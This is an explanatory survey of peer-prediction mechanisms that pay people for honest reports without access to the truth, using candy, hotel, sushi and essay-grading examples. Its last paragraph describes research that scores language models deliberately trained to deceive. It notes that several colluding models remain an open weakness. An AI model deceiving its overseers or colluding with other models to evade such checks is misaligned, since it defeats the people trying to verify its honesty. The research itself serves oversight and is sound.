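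Two additions affect which equilibrium pays most. The designer splits the participants into two groups and subtracts each group's payments from the other's, so that these payments sum to zero. Each person then receives a bonus that depends on two other people's reports. If those two report different signals, the bonus grows with the distance between their forecasts. If they report the same signal, any distance reduces the bonus. Nobody can influence her own bonus, so the bonus does not change anyone's best choice.

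The bonus is zero when everyone says "M&M", because nobody reports a different signal. When the children are honest, it averages about 0.024, because M&M holders and gummy-bear holders make different forecasts. If everyone garbles her signal in the same way, the forecasts move closer together and the bonus shrinks. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those that only relabel the signals. Equilibria in which people use different strategies can pay more in small groups, such as when each person always reports a different signal, but this advantage disappears as the group grows.

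Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, say that the Disagreement Mechanism needs at least six people. One of their own mechanisms closely resembles knowledge-free peer prediction but requires less of each person. Alice forecasts Chloe's answer before and after seeing Bob's, and Bob earns the amount by which her score improves. If everyone always gives the same answer, the forecast cannot improve and Bob earns nothing. With a logarithmic score, the three earn more in total by being honest than in any other equilibrium, except those that relabel the answers. Like knowledge-free peer prediction, the mechanism allows people's signals to follow different patterns, but it also prevents uninformative equilibria from paying more than honesty.

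### The three open questions

Zhang and Chen ended by asking whether a mechanism could work without the prior in every stochastically relevant case. The Disagreement Mechanism does not settle this, because its guarantees assume that any two people may hold any pair of signals, which excludes people who always see the same thing. In principle, however, the designer can ask everyone to report the common prior along with a signal. She fines anyone whose reported prior differs from the next person's, and uses the next person's version to run generalized peer prediction. If the others are honest, that version is correct, so lying about either the signal or the prior reduces a person's expected payment. But with only three guests and five possible ratings, each guest would have to report a prior containing 125 probabilities, so the practical question is how much of this reporting a designer can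 eliminate.

They also asked whether a designer who knows the prior can reach the limit for every signal-specific query, not just those that ask for the signal itself. She can if each honest answer identifies a signal, because she can translate the answer back into that signal and apply generalized peer prediction. This is impossible if honest answers must be randomised, as in some surveys that protect respondents on sensitive subjects. People are willing to randomise only if they expect the same payment from each answer, so they could always give the same answer without lowering their expected payment.

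In their earlier paper, Witkowski and Parkes dropped the common prior and solved the two-signal case by asking people for a forecast before their experience and another report afterwards. Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, proved that no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium for all groups whose members differ in both their beliefs and the way they form opinions. For example, one diner may expect others to share her taste, while another expects them to dislike whatever he likes. The first expects favourable reviews after a good meal, and the second expects them after a bad one. If both face the same payments, the same report is best for both in these two situations, but it is honest for only one of them.

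## What changes when people answer many questions?

When two people agree on a single question, a designer cannot tell whether they saw the same thing or give the same answer to everything. If they answer many similar questions, she can compare how often their answers match on the same question with how often they match on different questions. A *multi-task mechanism* uses reports on many similar tasks in this way to set each payment.

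### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced the idea in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). A worker earns 1 if her answer to a task matches a peer's answer to the same task. She loses 1 if it matches the peer's answer to a task she has not done.

Suppose the children in the candy example visit many houses. Two honest children at the same house name the same candy with probability 0.265 + 0.365 = 0.63. At different houses their candies are independent, so they match with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. The children earn money only for the difference between these two probabilities, which is 0.125.

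| What all the children do | Match at the same house | Match at different houses | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report honestly** | 0.63 | 0.505 | 0.125 |
| **Swap the names of the candies** | 0.63 | 0.505 | 0.125 |
| **Always say "M&M"** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Toss a coin** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Always saying "M&M" is still an equilibrium, because a child whose peers all do it expects 0 whatever she says. But the children no longer gain by coordinating on it.

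The penalty also gives the disappointed buyer from Miller and colleagues' example a reason to be honest. She thinks there is a 0.54 chance that the next buyer was pleased, but 65 per cent of buyers are pleased overall, so claiming to be pleased now earns her 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11, while admitting her disappointment earns her 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11. The designer does not need to know these percentages because they are reflected in the answers to other tasks.

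With three or more possible answers, this subtraction can fail. In the earlier hotel example, a guest who had a good stay expects 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for saying "good" but 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 for saying "excellent". *Correlated agreement*, which Victor Shnayder and three co-authors published in 2016, treats two different answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Good" and "excellent" then count as a match, and the guest expects 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21 for either. She no longer gains by exaggerating, but she doesn't lose by it either.

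Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism (2020) adds *dominant truthfulness*, meaning that honesty is a best choice whatever strategies the others use. The simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, works as follows.

1. Two people answer the same four tasks, which the designer splits into two pairs.
2. A pair of tasks counts only if each person answers "yes" to one task and "no" to the other. It scores 1 if the two people agree and −1 if they disagree. Any other pair scores 0.
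3. Each person earns the product of the two scores.

Honest children expect a score of 2 × (0.265 × 0.365 − 0.185²) = 0.125 for each pair of tasks, and therefore a payment of 0.125², or about 0.016. The expression in brackets is the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which gives the mechanism its name. Misreporting multiplies both of a child's expected scores by the same number between −1 and 1, so their product, the expected payment, cannot grow. If she lies at random about a quarter of her candies, that number is 0.5 and her expected payment falls to a quarter of what she would get by being honest. The argument holds for any strategy her peer might use, as long as neither child changes strategy from task to task.

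### Scoring a forecast without the outcome

These payments reward correlation with other people's answers, which is not the same as accuracy. Surrogate scoring rules, by Liu and colleagues, reward accuracy itself. They start from a reference answer that is sometimes wrong. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the reference says "no" when the truth is "yes", and *e*₀ the chance that it says "yes" when the truth is "no". If *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) are the scores of a forecast *q* against a true "yes" and a true "no", the surrogate scoring rule pays

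- [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*q*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the reference says "yes", and
- [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*q*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if it says "no".

In the rain example, the forecast of 0.7 scored 0.91 if it rained and 0.51 if it did not. With *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₀ = 0.3, the two payments are 1.07 and 0.27. If it rains, the forecaster expects 0.8 × 1.07 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.91. If it does not, she expects 0.3 × 1.07 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.51. The errors in the reference cancel out on average, so she has the same reason to be honest as if the designer knew the truth.

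The correction makes individual payments riskier as the reference becomes less accurate. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the same forecast earns 2.51 or −1.49, although the averages are still 0.91 and 0.51.

The reference comes from another participant. The designer picks a peer at random and turns her forecast into a label by a random draw, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" with probability 0.7. She does not know the error rates of these labels, but she can work them out from how often people agree. Suppose the event happens in 40 per cent of tasks, and the labels say "yes" 80 per cent of the time when it happens and 30 per cent of the time when it does not. The designer then observes three frequencies:

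- one label is "yes" with frequency 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50;
- two people's labels for the same task are both "yes" with frequency 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.31;
- three people's labels are all "yes" with frequency 0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.3³ = 0.221.

From 0.50, 0.31 and 0.221 alone, the designer can work out that there are two groups of tasks, one with 40 per cent of the tasks and a "yes" rate of 0.8, and the other with a rate of 0.3. She cannot tell from the frequencies in which group the event happened, because forecasters who all reversed their answers could produce the same numbers. To find out, she only needs to know whether the event happens in more or fewer than half of the tasks. If it happens in fewer than half, it must have happened in the smaller group. She may know, for example, whether more than half of a journal's studies replicate without knowing the exact share.

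In an earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), the designer pays nothing if everyone always says "yes", because all three frequencies are then 1 and the estimated error rates add up to 1.

### What the guarantee requires, and how it did on real forecasts

Under four assumptions, honesty is a dominant strategy in this mechanism, and it is strictly dominant whenever the other reports carry some information about the truth.

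- The tasks are independent and look alike in advance.
- Once the truth of a task is fixed, people's signals about it are independent of each other.
- The event does not happen in exactly half of the tasks, and the designer knows on which side of half it falls.
- Each person uses the same strategy on every task.

The scores exactly match those of the proper scoring rule only with infinitely many tasks and people. With large but finite numbers, the estimates are slightly off, but for suitable scoring rules, a person who lies to exploit the error loses more than they gain.

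The fourth assumption cannot simply be dropped. Liu and Chen point out that someone free to vary her strategy from task to task could happen to give exactly the answers that match the reference reports, and no honest answer can earn more than that. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), by Shi Feng, Fang-Yi Yu and Chen, studies people who adjust their strategies after seeing what earlier answers earned. Under correlated agreement, people who follow a certain family of learning rules based on accumulated payments come to answer honestly. Assuming only that they do about as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have done is not enough to guarantee this.

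Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 sets of forecasts whose outcomes were known. Seven came from two large forecasting projects, mostly on geopolitics, and seven from MIT studies with questions on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. They computed each person's score from the forecasts alone and compared it with that person's true accuracy. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, the correlation was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 datasets. The next best method, which scores forecasts against an adjusted average of everyone's forecasts, reached that level in at most 6, and the determinant mechanism in at most 2. Correlated agreement never did. Liu and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the other mechanisms were designed for different goals. The test shows that surrogate scores can measure accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they make people honest,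 because nobody made these forecasts for surrogate payments.

In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) used peer prediction scores to decide whose forecasts to trust before any outcome was known. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the best-scoring tenth of participants, or of the top ten if that was more people. Across the datasets they tested, this was consistently more accurate than four existing ways of combining forecasts. They tried five peer prediction mechanisms and found no statistically significant difference between them. The choice of mechanism seems to matter less for picking out good forecasters than for recovering their exact scores.

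### Comparing pairs of items

Many useful tasks do not look alike before people answer them. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and these comparisons depend on each other. For example, someone who prefers tuna to egg and egg to eel will probably prefer tuna to eel. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) used this dependence to set payments.

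Suppose Ida compares salmon with eel, Jun compares tuna with eel, and Kim compares tuna with salmon. Each says whether the first item is better. Ida earns 2 if her answer matches only Jun's, loses 2 if it matches only Kim's, and gets nothing if Jun and Kim give the same answer. This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus and penalty, apart from a factor of two, but the penalty comes from a related task chosen for the purpose.

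If Ida prefers salmon to eel, salmon is probably popular and eel probably is not. Tuna is then more likely to beat eel than to beat salmon, so Jun is more likely than Kim to say "yes". If Ida prefers eel, Jun is less likely than Kim to say "yes". Whatever Ida's signal is, Jun's is more likely than Kim's to agree with it. Chen and her co-authors call this property *uniform dominance*.

Suppose every ranking of the three items is equally likely, and people pick the better of two neighbouring items 70 per cent of the time and the better of the first and last items 90 per cent of the time. Ida's honest answer then matches Jun's with probability 0.58 and Kim's with probability 0.42, which earns her 0.32 on average. If she lies, she loses 0.32 on average. If everyone always says "yes", nobody earns anything.

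The proof relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if most people prefer tuna to egg and most prefer egg to eel, then the majority preferring tuna to eel must be larger than either of those majorities. Several standard models of rankings have this property. When it holds, honesty is a strict equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers. Each person needs to make only one comparison.

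Theorem 4 shows that the designer has almost no choice of payment. Any payment based on three yes-or-no reports that makes honesty strictly best in every case of uniform dominance must be a positive multiple of this one, plus an amount that depends only on the other two people's reports. She can scale up the payments, for example, or add 2 to each one so that nobody loses money.

The researchers tested the payment on existing data in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They derived comparisons from the rankings and averaged each person's payment over 100 random draws. More than 75 per cent of people earned a positive amount when their real preferences were used, compared with about 50 per cent when everyone's answers were replaced with random ones. A person who answered at random while the others were honest also tended to earn less. But all 249 were women aged 30 to 49, mostly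 raised in the same part of Japan, and the researchers had chosen them to avoid major violations of transitivity. Even in this group, up to a quarter of honest people would have earned nothing or lost money.

The same payment rule can use friendships instead of rankings, rewarding agreement with a friend and penalising agreement with a stranger. Among 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, honest answers about listening to Lady Gaga earned 0.37 on average, while random answers earned close to zero.

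The mechanism is less suited to divided opinions. Chen and her co-authors give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and reliable. If a buyer who wants the newest technology is paid according to the answers of two who want a cheap, reliable phone, she may earn more by lying. This would also matter for language models when raters disagree about what makes an answer good.

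### What if everyone looks at something easier?

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but people can still be rewarded for agreeing about something other than what they were asked to judge. Alice Gao, who had led the candy experiment, raised this objection with two new co-authors, Wright and Leyton-Brown, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). They consider students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but seeing its length doesn't, so students could agree by grading on length instead.

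In the candy example, suppose 40 per cent of houses have a red door. The children say "M&M" at red doors and "gummy bear" everywhere else, without looking at their candy. Their answers always match for the same house, and match for different houses with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, each child earns 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 on average, nearly four times the 0.125 they would earn by answering honestly.

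Surrogate scoring fails in the same way. If everyone forecasts "yes" with certainty at red doors and "no" elsewhere, all three agreement frequencies are 0.40 and the equations give error rates of zero, so the designer would conclude that the labels are perfect. The assumption of independent signals excludes this case, and Liu and colleagues say that no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts without access to the truth when people share such side information. But a designer cannot easily check whether people share it on her tasks.

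A mechanism designed without information about the statistical pattern of signals cannot distinguish which signal people are reporting. If a cue that takes no effort follows the same pattern as the signal that takes effort, both earn the same payment, and everyone is better off using the cue. Therefore, for every mechanism of this kind, there are situations in which all participants prefer the cue to honest work.

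Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend checking a few answers instead. A teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays, students earn a reward for agreeing with those grades, and all other grading earns a flat amount. If a student would read carefully for 10 cents, and careful reading raises her expected reward by a dollar when the essay she is grading is checked, the teacher needs to check one essay in ten. Adding peer prediction to the unchecked essays does not reduce that share for any mechanism they examined, and it can increase it, because each student then has another reason to stick with the cue that the others are using. This is a strong argument for spot checks wherever trusted graders exist, but spot checks don't work for matters of taste or for facts that only the participants know.

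### What if people know more than they can say?

A grader who can answer only "pass" or "fail" usually has a more detailed opinion. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) model that opinion as a number made up of the essay's quality and the grader's own error. Both follow the same bell curve centred on zero, and the teacher announces the cutoff for a pass.

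Under output agreement, graders won't keep to any cutoff other than zero. If the cutoff is 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay, but she thinks there is only a 0.48 chance that her peer's impression is above the cutoff, so she does better to fail it. Once graders near the cutoff do this, the effective cutoff rises, which gives others the same reason to switch, until everyone fails every essay. Even a cutoff of zero is unstable, since a small error in either direction starts the same process.

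Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment prevents this collapse, but the teacher can no longer choose the cutoff. Suppose she sets it at 1, which about 24 per cent of impressions exceed. A grader whose impression is just below 1 puts the chance that a peer will pass the essay at 0.34. The grader therefore expects a payment of 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 for passing it and −0.10 for failing it. Graders do better by passing such essays, so the effective cutoff falls until it reaches zero, where half of the essays pass. The robust Bayesian truth serum and the determinant mechanism lead to the same cutoff in this model.

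The answers remain informative, but "pass" may no longer mean what the teacher intended. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer grades, such as low, medium and high, and paying by correlated agreement. The teacher then converts the grades to "pass" or "fail". This makes more cutoffs stable. Surrogate scoring is less exposed to the problem because people report a probability, which can express how sure they are.

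### Scoring datasets and language models

Chen's recent work applies the determinant idea to a whole dataset from a single source. In *Data Reliability Scoring*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) ask how to judge reported data using outside observations. For example, they might use death counts to judge a government's reported COVID cases without knowing exactly how deaths relate to true cases. For each reported value, they treat the distribution of outside observations as a vector. Their *Gram determinant score* measures the volume that these vectors span. If the source mixes up its categories, the vectors become more alike and the volume shrinks. Up to scaling, it is the only score that ranks datasets in the same order whatever the outside observations are. But no score can always rank datasets by their number of errors, even when most entries are correct.

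In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score language models with a mechanism adapted from Schoenebeck and Yu's. A small model makes forecasts, and the models under test score higher the more their answers improve those forecasts. A model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy when it was retrained to prefer high-scoring answers, although the forecasting model had only 135 million parameters. Small models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. The theorems cover a model that deceives on its own, not several that collude, so the problem of the red doors remains open here too.
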